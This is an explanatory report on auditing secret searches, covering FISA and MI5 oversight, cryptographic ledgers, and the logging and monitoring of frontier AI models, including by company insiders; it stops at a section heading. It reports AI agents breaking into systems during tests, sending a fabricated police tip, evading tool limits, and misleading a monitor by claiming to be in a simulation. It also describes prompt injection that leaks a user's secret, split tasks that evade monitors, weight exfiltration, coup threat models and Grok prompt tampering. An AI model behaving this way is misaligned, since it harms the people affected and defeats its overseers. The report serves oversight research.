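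The government had 180 days to publish the ruling and missed the deadline of 13 September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now under Jay Clayton, is responsible for publishing it. The ruling was still unpublished on 24 November, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for a copy, according to its announcement.

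Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The missed deadline for publishing the ruling is documented, but outsiders can't judge the motive without reading the ruling. In April the press reported that the administration was appealing. That might explain some reluctance to publish, but not complete silence, because the law allows the government to black out sensitive passages, or to publish a summary if even an edited text would harm national security.

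Lawsuits for government records are a slow alternative. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued in 2024 for FBI records covering about 14 months of Section 702 violations. *FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) reports that there may be 39,650 pages, possibly including duplicates. The FBI planned to release the first 128 pages in August 2026 and more each month. At 128 pages a month, the release would take about 26 years.

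### What published counts leave open

An agency can publish statistics on how often it searches without revealing whom it searches for. But these statistics often raise questions that only someone with access to the log can answer.

The FBI may search Section 702 data for evidence that prosecutors must give to defendants. It made 17 such searches of Americans' data in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 1,083 in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which wants tighter limits on these searches, told The American Prospect that either the bureau had become far more careful about defendants' rights or it was misusing the exception, and she thinks misuse is more likely. One large prosecution could also account for hundreds of the searches, just as one cyber investigation produced most of the FBI's 2021 peak. The total is equally consistent with all three explanations, but a cleared reviewer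 could find out which is right by reading the stated reasons for the searches.

Precise counts can also give secrets away. If a small company reported one secret order for customer data this year and none last year, a customer who was a spy might guess that the order was about them. US law therefore lets companies report the number of national security orders they receive, but only in ranges, such as 0 to 499.

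### When secrecy ends a lawsuit

Someone who suspects an improper search could sue and ask a judge to order the release of the log. In the United States, the government can then invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court if disclosure would harm national security. The head of the department concerned must claim the privilege personally.

The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on state secrets in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians who had died in an Air Force plane crash wanted the accident report, and the court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, the families said it contained evidence of negligence and no military secrets, but a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005.

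The state secrets privilege can end a lawsuit over surveillance. Plaintiffs usually have to show that the government collected or searched their messages, and the proof is classified. If the government can't defend itself without revealing secrets, the judge may dismiss the case. This happened to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, when it challenged the NSA's collection of internet traffic. An appeals court ended the case in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2023.

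FISA has a procedure for judges to examine secret surveillance evidence in private. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this procedure does not replace the state secrets privilege in such cases, though privacy advocates had hoped it would.

The government's argument has some force. If a lawsuit could make an agency confirm or deny that it was watching someone, a foreign agent could sue to find out. But the rule also gives great power to a department head who has something to hide. If the log might prove that the department's search was illegal, the department head could ask the court to keep the log out of the case.

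### What Britain's commissioner learned, and how late

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. It can consider secret evidence in closed sessions without showing it to the person who complained, so secrecy does not have to end a case. The tribunal's most revealing judgment concerns how little outside reviewers knew about the way MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, handled data.

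MI5 holds large collections of personal and communications data, mostly about people it does not suspect of anything. The law requires it to limit copies of what it collects and to delete material it no longer needs. Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, alleged that it had broken these rules for years.

According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International- And* (2023), MI5 admitted that it had known since late 2015 of possible failures, and since May 2016 of a very high risk that it was breaking the law. It also admitted that it should have told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the independent judge who inspects the agencies, in 2016. It did not do so until 21 February 2019.

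The commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, sent inspectors to MI5 within weeks of learning about the problem, and in April 2019 he concluded that MI5 had held and handled data unlawfully. The home secretary made the problem public in a statement to Parliament in May. Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023) reports that in January 2023 the tribunal found "very serious failings" going back to 2014, and found that successive home secretaries had not made proper enquiries.

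The commissioner had a legal right to inspect MI5's records and strong protection from dismissal, but neither helped while he did not know where to look. Approval in advance had the same weakness. The official code for one type of warrant required each application to contain an assurance that MI5 would keep the material no longer than necessary, but a minister or judge reading the assurance could not see what was still on MI5's computers.

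The Investigatory Powers Tribunal had not known either when it ruled on MI5's use of the same kinds of data in 2016 and 2018. It later found that MI5 had breached its duty of candour, which requires it to tell a court everything relevant, even if unhelpful. The tribunal then had to consider whether to reopen the earlier case.

An inspector depends less on an agency's honesty if he can examine its computers without warning, test whether it deletes what it says it deletes, and talk to junior technical staff in private. MI5's failures concerned storage, not individual searches, but an inspector who reads only the log an agency hands over could miss improper searches in the same way.

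The tribunal's judgment is also a good model for publishing findings about secret work. 11KBW (2023), the chambers of two of MI5's barristers, notes that the tribunal issued an open judgment and a closed one. In the open version, the tribunal called the computer systems "TE" and "TE2" for security reasons, but still disclosed what MI5 used TE for, which rules MI5 broke, when MI5 knew and whom it failed to tell. The US government could probably publish the FISC ruling in a similar form.

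### Sealed commitments on a public ledger

Under all these arrangements, the public has to trust someone who has seen the secrets. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, propose a way for anyone to check part of the work directly. Their main example comes from the courts rather than intelligence. American investigators use court orders to get customers' data from technology companies, and judges often keep these orders secret for a time and sometimes forget to release them.

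The proposal starts with a public ledger, a list that anyone can read but nobody can edit, which a Merkle tree could help to protect. Only judges, investigators and companies add to it, and they post cryptographic commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The judge's computer hashes the text of the order together with a long random number:

commitment = H(order, random number)

A judge can hash a secret order together with a random number and post the hash on a public ledger. The random number stops outsiders from working out the order by hashing guesses. When the order no longer needs to be secret, the judge publishes it with the random number, and anyone can hash the two together and check that the result matches the ledger.

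One order for an email account would go through four steps:

1. The judge signs the order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date when its secrecy ends.
2. The investigators send their request to the email company. They post a commitment to the request and a proof that it matches the judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the investigators' commitment, then hands over the data. It posts a commitment to what it sent and a proof that the order covered it.
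4. Anyone can check the proofs. When the secrecy date arrives, anyone can ask the judge to open the first commitment.

### Proving that a request followed the rules

The proofs in steps 2 and 3 are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a classic example, Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. Ben holds one ball in each hand, puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be right only half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. So 20 correct answers in a row should convince Ben that the colours differ, but he still doesn't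 know which ball is red.

Frankle and colleagues' system uses a newer kind of proof that needs only one short message. Investigators could use it to prove that the email address in their request is the one the judge approved, without revealing the address to the public. If linking a request to one particular order would reveal too much, they could prove that it matches one of the last 1,000 orders without saying which.

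Each proof was 287 bytes. It took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create and less than half a second to check. The main technical weakness is that setting up the system requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several trusted institutions each supply part of the randomness and destroy it afterwards. Forgery is then impossible as long as at least one of them behaves properly.

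### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

The third tool, joint computation, produces statistics from secret numbers. Suppose Judge A has issued seven orders and Judge B has issued four. Each judge splits their number into three random parts that add up to it and sends one part to each of three courts.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A's parts | 52 | −31 | −14 | 7 |
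| Judge B's parts | −20 | 9 | 15 | 4 |
| Each court's total | 32 | −22 | 1 | 11 |

Each court publishes only its own total, and the three totals add up to 11, the correct number of orders. No court can work out from the parts it received how many orders either judge issued. With only two judges, each could subtract their own number from 11 to find the other's, but with hundreds of judges they could not.

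Frankle and colleagues designed this for the roughly 900 federal judges, whose numbers the 12 regional appeals courts would add up. The judges' numbers stay secret as long as at least one of the 12 courts keeps its parts of them secret. In a simulation on one computer, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Harder calculations, such as counting the judges who had issued more than ten orders to Google, could take tens of minutes. In 2018 the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges, according to MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where some of the team worked.

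### What happens if the entries are false

| Tool | What it proves | If someone enters false facts |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The document existed on that date and has not changed since | The ledger preserves a false document |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret entries fit together according to a stated rule | The proof is still valid, but it describes events that did not happen |
| Joint computation | The total is correct for the numbers supplied | The total is wrong, and nobody can tell from the calculation |

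Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make the ledger match real events, so their design relies on the participants watching one another. If investigators post one request to the ledger and send the company another, the company can see the difference and tell the judge. But investigators and a company who work together could post nothing, or post false but consistent entries. The remaining safeguard is a trial, where a judge could ask for the ledger entries behind the evidence.

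Frankle and colleagues suggest that the FISC could also use their system, but both safeguards would be weak for the FBI's Section 702 searches. When an employee searches data the bureau already holds, no company is involved, and little of what the employee finds will reach a trial. The FBI's unlogged uses of the filter tool would not have reached the ledger either. MI5 could have posted a valid proof that every warrant application contained the required assurance, while the data stayed on its computers.

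The tools could still make some kinds of cheating harder. The FBI could post a commitment to each search and each approval on the ledger, and prove that an authorised person had approved the search before it ran, which would stop anyone from backdating an approval. The ledger would also show how many entries existed, so an inspector who received 7,413 records could confirm that the FBI had not held any back. But a proof can't show the public whether the reason for a search was good, so someone with a clearance would still have to read the reasons.

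Even if a ledger's entries are meaningless strings, outsiders can see how many there are and when they arrive. A foreign service that saw a jump in entries an hour after a secret meeting could infer that the FBI knew about the meeting. The FBI could post its entries in batches at fixed times, but outsiders would then have to wait longer for evidence that an entry existed.

The most awkward case is a rule that is itself secret. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* had earlier proposed using similar proofs in this case. An agency could prove that its actions were consistent with a court ruling that nobody outside may read. But people can't object to a rule they can't read. If Wyden is right about the secret interpretation of Section 702, an agency could prove that it had followed that interpretation, and Americans would still not know what it allows.

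## What has to be logged when the system is a frontier model?

A log for a frontier model has to cover the whole session: who asked, which model answered, what instructions it had, what it wrote and what it did with its tools. Even a full record can leave the user's purpose unclear, and the logs contain so much text that software has to read most of it. The biggest gap is that anyone with a copy of the model can run it on a machine that keeps no log. Researchers have proposed several ways to detect this, but most are still prototypes.

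### From a search term to a session

A police database search fits on one line of a log and ends when the database returns a record. A query to a frontier model can run to several pages of free text, and the answer depends on more than that text. The organisation running the model usually gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users may never see. The software may also add documents or notes saved from earlier sessions. If someone edits the system prompt, the model may answer a question it refused the day before.

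Models also work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and choose each step after seeing the result of the last. An agent can search the web, run code, send emails and change files, and it can continue long after the user has left. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated four incidents in 2026 in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, during which no human sent a message. A reviewer who saw only the opening prompt would know very little about what the agent did.

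Agents can also hand work to other agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if one agent asks another to delete a file, it can become unclear who is responsible. The same thing happens when an agency head's order passes through a deputy and a manager before an analyst runs the search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping these records coherent.

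### What the log must hold

Researchers who test agents already keep very full logs. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a tool that saves everything the model was shown before each step, every tool it could use and every file it changed. The tool also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the same name may not always lead to the same underlying model. Together with the Singapore list and the advice on delegation, this suggests the following fields:

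| Field | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| User, and whoever ordered the work | Tie the session to a person |
| Model version, requested and reported | Spot a special version with fewer limits |
| System prompt and safety settings | See whether someone loosened the rules, and when |
| Prompts, added documents and saved notes | Learn what the model was working from |
| Outputs, and any written reasoning | See what the user received and how the model explained its steps |
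| Tool actions, with their details and results | Follow what the agent did outside the conversation |
| Approvals | Find out who allowed a risky step |
| Delegated agents, with the task and authority each received | Trace an action back to the original request |

Tool actions need to be logged because the final answer can look harmless. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with invented data. A user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The web page the agent fetched contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent it, then replied to the user with only the opening hours.

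The law requires less than this. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", but many uses of a frontier model fall outside the high-risk category. A voluntary checklist from the security group OWASP is more specific about agents, calling for logs of security-critical actions to include who approved each one, when, with what details and with what outcome. International and European standards for AI logging were still drafts in October 2026, judging by the references in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026).

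An agent with an administrator's powers could also tamper with a log by deleting the record of its own actions. A cybersecurity centre at NIST has called for logs that agents can't alter, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Sending each entry to an outside custodian would help, as it does with human administrators.

Logs this full contain a lot of private material. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of each tool's inputs and outputs instead of the text itself. A reviewer could use the hashes to confirm that a particular document passed through the agent, but would need the text to judge whether the request was proper, so somebody still has to keep the text.

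### When the provider keeps no copy

Under zero data retention, an AI provider keeps no copy of a customer's prompts and outputs. Companies and governments have good reasons to want this, since a provider's archive of their secrets would be worth stealing. But it means that only the customer has a log, if anyone does. If the person whose queries need review runs the customer's organisation, they may also control the log. For officials, the government's contract with the provider determines which records each side keeps.

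A provider that deletes transcripts can still screen queries as they arrive and block some of them, but it can't search them again later with better criteria. Anthropic found one of its four incidents by scanning old transcripts about seven months after it happened.

Confidential computing goes further than a promise to delete prompts, because the processor encrypts its memory so that even the provider can't read a prompt while the model is working on it. Shiina and colleagues describe an OpenAI system, Private Safety Processing, that tries to reconcile this privacy with safety checks by reviewing content automatically and releasing only a few predefined signals. A reviewer who receives a signal learns that something may be wrong but has little material for judging it.

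### Why purpose is harder to judge

A user can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) contains test tasks with between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven. In one example, an agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords, sends it, collects the passwords and logs in. It doesn't send the stolen data to the attacker until the 68th message.

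Reading each request separately works badly when a user splits a task across several requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that the parts of a split task resemble ordinary questions, while cruder attempts to trick a model resemble requests it would refuse. Monitors that used a user's other queries consistently did better than monitors that checked each conversation alone, although mixing in harmless queries made detection harder.

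A powerful person can get around that kind of memory by using several people. Suppose an agency head wants to find and remove internal critics. One aide asks a model to summarise staff complaints, another asks it to work out who wrote them, and a third asks it for grounds for dismissing a few named employees. No aide's history looks especially bad, and the head's name appears in none of them. A reviewer would have to connect the three sessions, which is much easier if the log of each one includes who ordered the work.

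Legitimate work can also look alarming. A fraud detective and a fraudster may ask the same question about how a scam works, and an analyst studying a possible coup abroad may write prompts much like a plotter's. The policies behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a program that screens text for harmful content, allow for few legitimate questions about chemical or nuclear weapons, for example, but many about drugs and fraud, with many false alarms expected on hate speech and self-harm. When the text is ambiguous, a stated reason and a case number may be the best evidence a reviewer has.

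### Letting software read first

Review by AI usually works in stages. Small programs called classifiers score each message or session, often fast enough to block it. A larger model then reads or summarises what they flag, and people look at the worst cases. After its security incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken nearly 400 people a year. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

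Pramod and colleagues tested 17 versions of such monitors on about 6,200 artificial sessions. When they allowed false alarms on up to 10 percent of harmless sessions, most monitors caught 78 to 96 percent of the split-up tasks. But because misuse is rare, a real service using that setting would get far more false alarms than true ones.

The monitors' mistakes depended on what they judged. One that read the whole conversation and judged the requests did little better than chance when the harmful instruction came from an email or another outside source, but a version that judged the agent's actions handled those cases well. Another arrangement, in which one model picked out quotations and a second scored them, caught 93 percent of the split-up tasks, but the second model could not score anything the first left out.

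On split-up tasks, the monitors that judged actions raised their first alarm between the first harmful step and the completion of the plan in only 33 to 50 percent of cases. Most of the other alarms came too early, during preparation. Poor timing is a serious problem in a monitor that blocks work automatically, but a much smaller one in a later audit, where the reviewer can read the rest of the session.

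Many monitors also flagged sessions in which the model had refused to help. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. But a query audit examines the user as well as the model, so a reviewer would want to know that an official had made an improper request, even if the model refused it.

The monitors are probably less accurate than these error rates suggest. One AI model wrote nearly all the sessions, and the results are weak evidence of how the monitors would perform against a user who knows how they work and tries to fool them. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested new monitors on its old incidents. In the worst incident, Claude had uploaded malicious software to a public site while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. A monitor that read this reasoning treated it as true and missed the attack. A human user could similarly describe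 a real operation as a training exercise, so reviewers should give more weight to what an agent did than to anyone's explanation of it.

### Who controls the reviewing model

An executive or administrator under review might also control the AI that reads the log. They could tell it to ignore one account, raise the score needed for an alarm, or replace it with a weaker model. They could also privately test prompts on it until they found wording that raised no alarm. None of this would delete or change log entries, so making the log tamper-evident would not reveal it.

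Outsiders would struggle to notice changes to a system's instructions or classifiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found little research on whether such changes can be reliably detected from outside. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that anyone who calls a record "verified" should say who checked it and how independent the checker was from whoever acted.

The reviewing model therefore needs its own log of its version, instructions and alarm threshold, and an outside custodian should hold a copy. An independent reviewer could also plant improper sessions to see whether the model flags them, or run another company's model over the log that the first model reviewed. A model may share blind spots with the one it reviews, and in Anthropic's search, Claude reviewed Claude's transcripts. Anthropic has since given METR, an outside evaluation group, wide access to investigate the incidents.

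### Seventy-two days to find a false tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October and said it had discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the tip was sent, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police had filtered the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives, but they called the delay "unacceptable".

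No user had asked for the tip. Claude was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Any rule designed to detect only forbidden actions might not have flagged the session.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some involved US government websites. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, which is plausible for a tip that went to spam. But a similar delay after a serious action, such as an agent copying a list of informants, would give someone plenty of time to use the list.

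The January incident took longer to find, at seven months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but left out some sessions with internet access, so it missed the incident. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The evidence had existed all along, but the reviewers didn't have a complete list of places to search.

Live checks can shorten such delays. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, announced in August, that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because that session apparently had permission to use the web.

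### Copies that run outside the log

All of this covers only the sessions that pass through the logged service. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in ordinary files. Anyone with those files and enough suitable chips can run the model without the service's log, system prompt or classifiers. This leaves a bigger gap than the FBI's filter tool, which failed to log one function, because nothing done with a copied model reaches the service's log. Anyone can make a copy if the company publishes the weights, and a thief or an employee with access to its research machines might do so even if it keeps them private.

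One proposed check is to account for computing time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies estimate each customer's total computation by multiplying the chips' top speed, the share of it in use, the running time and the number of chips. They would then compare the total with the hours they billed. An auditor could similarly look for chip time with no matching log entries. This method suits searches for large hidden projects, but not for one person's questions. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day, and a private session on eight chips for an hour would use 0.03 percent of them, which ordinary repairs and idle time could easily hide.

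Auditors could also measure the chips themselves. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around a chip's power cable and compared the current with recordings of the work its operator had declared. The method detected all 188 episodes of model training hidden among declared use, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate that would produce about 114 an hour across 1,000 chips. More importantly for a query audit, the experiment looked for hidden training, whereas an unlogged conversation would draw current much like a logged one. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving chips calculations that take a known time, so that a late answer suggests other work, but this too measures a chip's activity rather than what it is being used for.

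Trusted hardware could enforce logging of the model's use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that some current chips can produce a signed statement of which software they loaded, which a remote reviewer can check against the manufacturer's records. Shiina and colleagues used this feature to build a service in which no user data can leave the protected area until a separate log confirms an entry with the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The service slowed a set of agent tasks by only 0.44 percent.

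That prototype protects users from the provider, so it would have to be changed to help a reviewer check the users. A company might encrypt its model's weights and release the key only to machines running approved logging software. The chips needed for this are already on sale, but the scheme would fail if anyone had kept an earlier, unencrypted copy of the weights.

Auditors could also rerun a sample of logged sessions on a separate, trusted machine. Models choose their words partly at random, but if the log keeps the random numbers, the second machine can check whether the recorded answer is one the model was likely to give. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) developed this method to catch thieves who hide pieces of the weights inside normal answers. In tests on a fairly small model, the method cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less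 than half a percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. In a query audit, rerunning sessions could expose a falsified answer or a secretly swapped model, but not a session missing from the log.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Auditors could use this record to look for answers that left the building without a log entry. The design doesn't include re-running sessions, which others would have to do. It also doesn't directly prevent hidden work inside the building, where someone could read an answer on a screen and carry it out in a notebook.

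None of these checks can yet rule out that someone has queried an unlogged copy of the model, and all of them require auditors to know where the chips are. For now, controlling the weights is a more practical safeguard. A company can limit who may copy them, require a second person to approve each copy, and send a record of every copy to an outside custodian.

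## Who can review how an AI company's leaders use its own models?

No outsider currently has a clear right to review how an AI company's leaders use its models. Company boards can ask for the logs, and outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the published plans for those evaluators mostly concern how the models behave. Recent laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to manage catastrophic risks, but would probably not cover a chief executive who used an unreleased model to investigate critics.

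### How private access could become power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out how a company's leaders could use AI to seize control of a country. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order, but AI could replace them. Davidson and his colleagues see three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces staff with AI systems trained to obey the leader.
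- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive orders the AI systems that build the next model to make it secretly loyal. That model does the same to its successor, until loyal systems reach the government or the armed forces.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the strongest model to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

Query audits matter most when leaders have exclusive access to a model. Companies will probably restrict dangerous capabilities, even among their own staff. But a chief executive could demand a version with no limits or monitoring, arguing that this would save time or reduce the company's legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Senior leaders can also direct computing power to their own projects. Once AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees will need the best models, so fewer will be able to notice how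 leaders use them.

### Doubts about the scenario

In April 2025 Davidson and his colleagues wrote that all three dangers depended on AI far more advanced than any that existed then. AI has improved greatly since, so this is less reassuring now.

A bigger reason for doubt is that a company has no army. To stage a coup, its leaders would have to hack military robots, supply the armed forces with secretly loyal AI, or build weapons without anyone noticing. The first two depend on armed forces replacing many soldiers with autonomous machines. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that military coups are very rare in mature democracies. He worries more about elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. A chief executive could help a president do this.

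Competition should also help, because no company's leaders have exclusive access if their rivals have equally good models. Forethought accepts that one dominant company would be much more dangerous than several, but points out that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. Some models are never released. According to the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report describes an internal-only model that is somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5.

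Finally, a leader who wanted to seize power could remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this, but replies that a leader can't unilaterally remove some safeguards, such as government oversight, and that people may never consider seizing power if they don't see an easy opportunity.

The case for auditing leaders doesn't depend on the risk of a coup. A chief executive could use a private model to work out which employee had talked to a journalist, or to look for embarrassing facts about a regulator. Both are close to what police officers and officials have done with databases.

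### What Forethought would log and share

Forethought proposes that companies log how people use their models and later review patterns of activity alongside each user's role and duties. Knowing a user's job helps reviewers judge a session that could be innocent or harmful. For example, a security engineer has a reason to look for flaws in a military network if the company has a contract to protect it, but a chief executive working alone at night probably doesn't.

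Models without safety limits need tighter control. Companies could allow access to them only through a service that logs every request, require several people to approve access, or avoid making such models. Forethought wants this security to work against senior executives as well as outsiders, since executives can demand permissions that a hacker would have to steal.

To detect tampering, a company could hash a model's weights as soon as training ends, store the hash in several safe places, and check regularly that the weights still match it. This would expose a later change to the weights but not a secret loyalty that somebody put in during training. To find one, auditors would need the training data and code, and a record of who had changed them.

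The model itself would also have to follow the rules for its use. It would refuse to help anyone get around the company's security or build a secret loyalty into another model, and it could alert independent people if someone asked for help with a coup. People would need to check such alerts carefully.

Forethought would also share access, so that nobody has a powerful capability alone. How widely depends on the capability:

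| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy | The public where possible; otherwise staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| AI research | The company's employees and its auditors |
| Hacking | First, only the people who secure critical systems, with several parties watching |
| Weapons design | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |

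Sharing access to a model can check a company's leaders even if nobody reads the logs, because others can use the same model to spot or counter a leader's plan. But each additional user might misuse or leak the model, so Forethought would not share weapons-design capabilities widely.

### What Anthropic's documents say about insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, recommends that AI developers have an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. The recommendation takes effect once AI can replace a company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

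However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful companies held back while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument against pausing research unilaterally, but a weak one against logging the chief executive's queries, which would put a company at almost no competitive disadvantage.

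Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by human insiders. If the company makes no exceptions, this would cover executives who tampered with a model. It might not cover an executive who asked a finished model for help against a political opponent, since that isn't AI development. The plan doesn't specify who would investigate an alert about the chief executive.

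Anthropic also did not design its existing security to guard against such people. In May 2025, it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security standard at the time had to withstand.

Several recent lapses show that logging can fail by accident, even inside a careful company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who helped train Anthropic's models could use them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Mowshowitz notes that the August 2026 report also disclosed a case in which AI agents had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Anthropic says it has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents.

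No leading AI company appears to have a public list of who may use its models with the safety limits removed, or to have published an audit of its chief executive's queries. Companies may have internal rules on both, but outsiders can't tell whether those rules exist or whether anyone enforces them.

### The unauthorised changes to Grok

The best-documented case of an insider changing a company's model happened at xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change.

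On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May someone had bypassed its normal review and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, telling Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its software missed. Publishing the prompts was the most useful, because it gave outsiders something to examine. But readers can't easily confirm that the published prompt is the one Grok is using.

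The company never publicly named the person responsible for the May change. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, which led to speculation that he was involved, but no published evidence connects him to the change. An independent reviewer with a copy of the change log could have settled the question. Without such a review, the public has to rely on the account of a company that Musk controls.

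Users discovered both changes because Grok's behaviour was visible to them. Nobody outside would see an executive's private session with an unreleased model.

A model can also favour its owner without being told to. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company, and xAI then changed the prompt. This was much milder than the secret loyalty Forethought fears, and it was easy to see because Grok displayed its searches.

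### What the law adds

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the most capable models.

| | Internal use | Incidents | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments | Report to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks; large developers must offer an anonymous channel |
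| RAISE Act | Published safety rules similar to California's | Report within 72 hours | No section of its own |
| EU code | Covers risks throughout a model's life, but the AI Act largely leaves out models used only for internal processes | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Companies promise not to retaliate, and remind staff of their rights every year |

Under SB 53, a company must normally share reports from its anonymous channel with its officers and directors every quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This exception is useful because it keeps the complaint from going straight to the accused, although their colleagues on the board still decide what to do about it.

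The main gap in these laws is what they count as harm. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. If a chief executive used a model to build files on critics, the harm would fall far below those thresholds. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover such files. But the company would still have to discover and report the misuse, and a chief executive could obstruct both.

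None of the three requires a company to log its leaders' queries or show them to anyone.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

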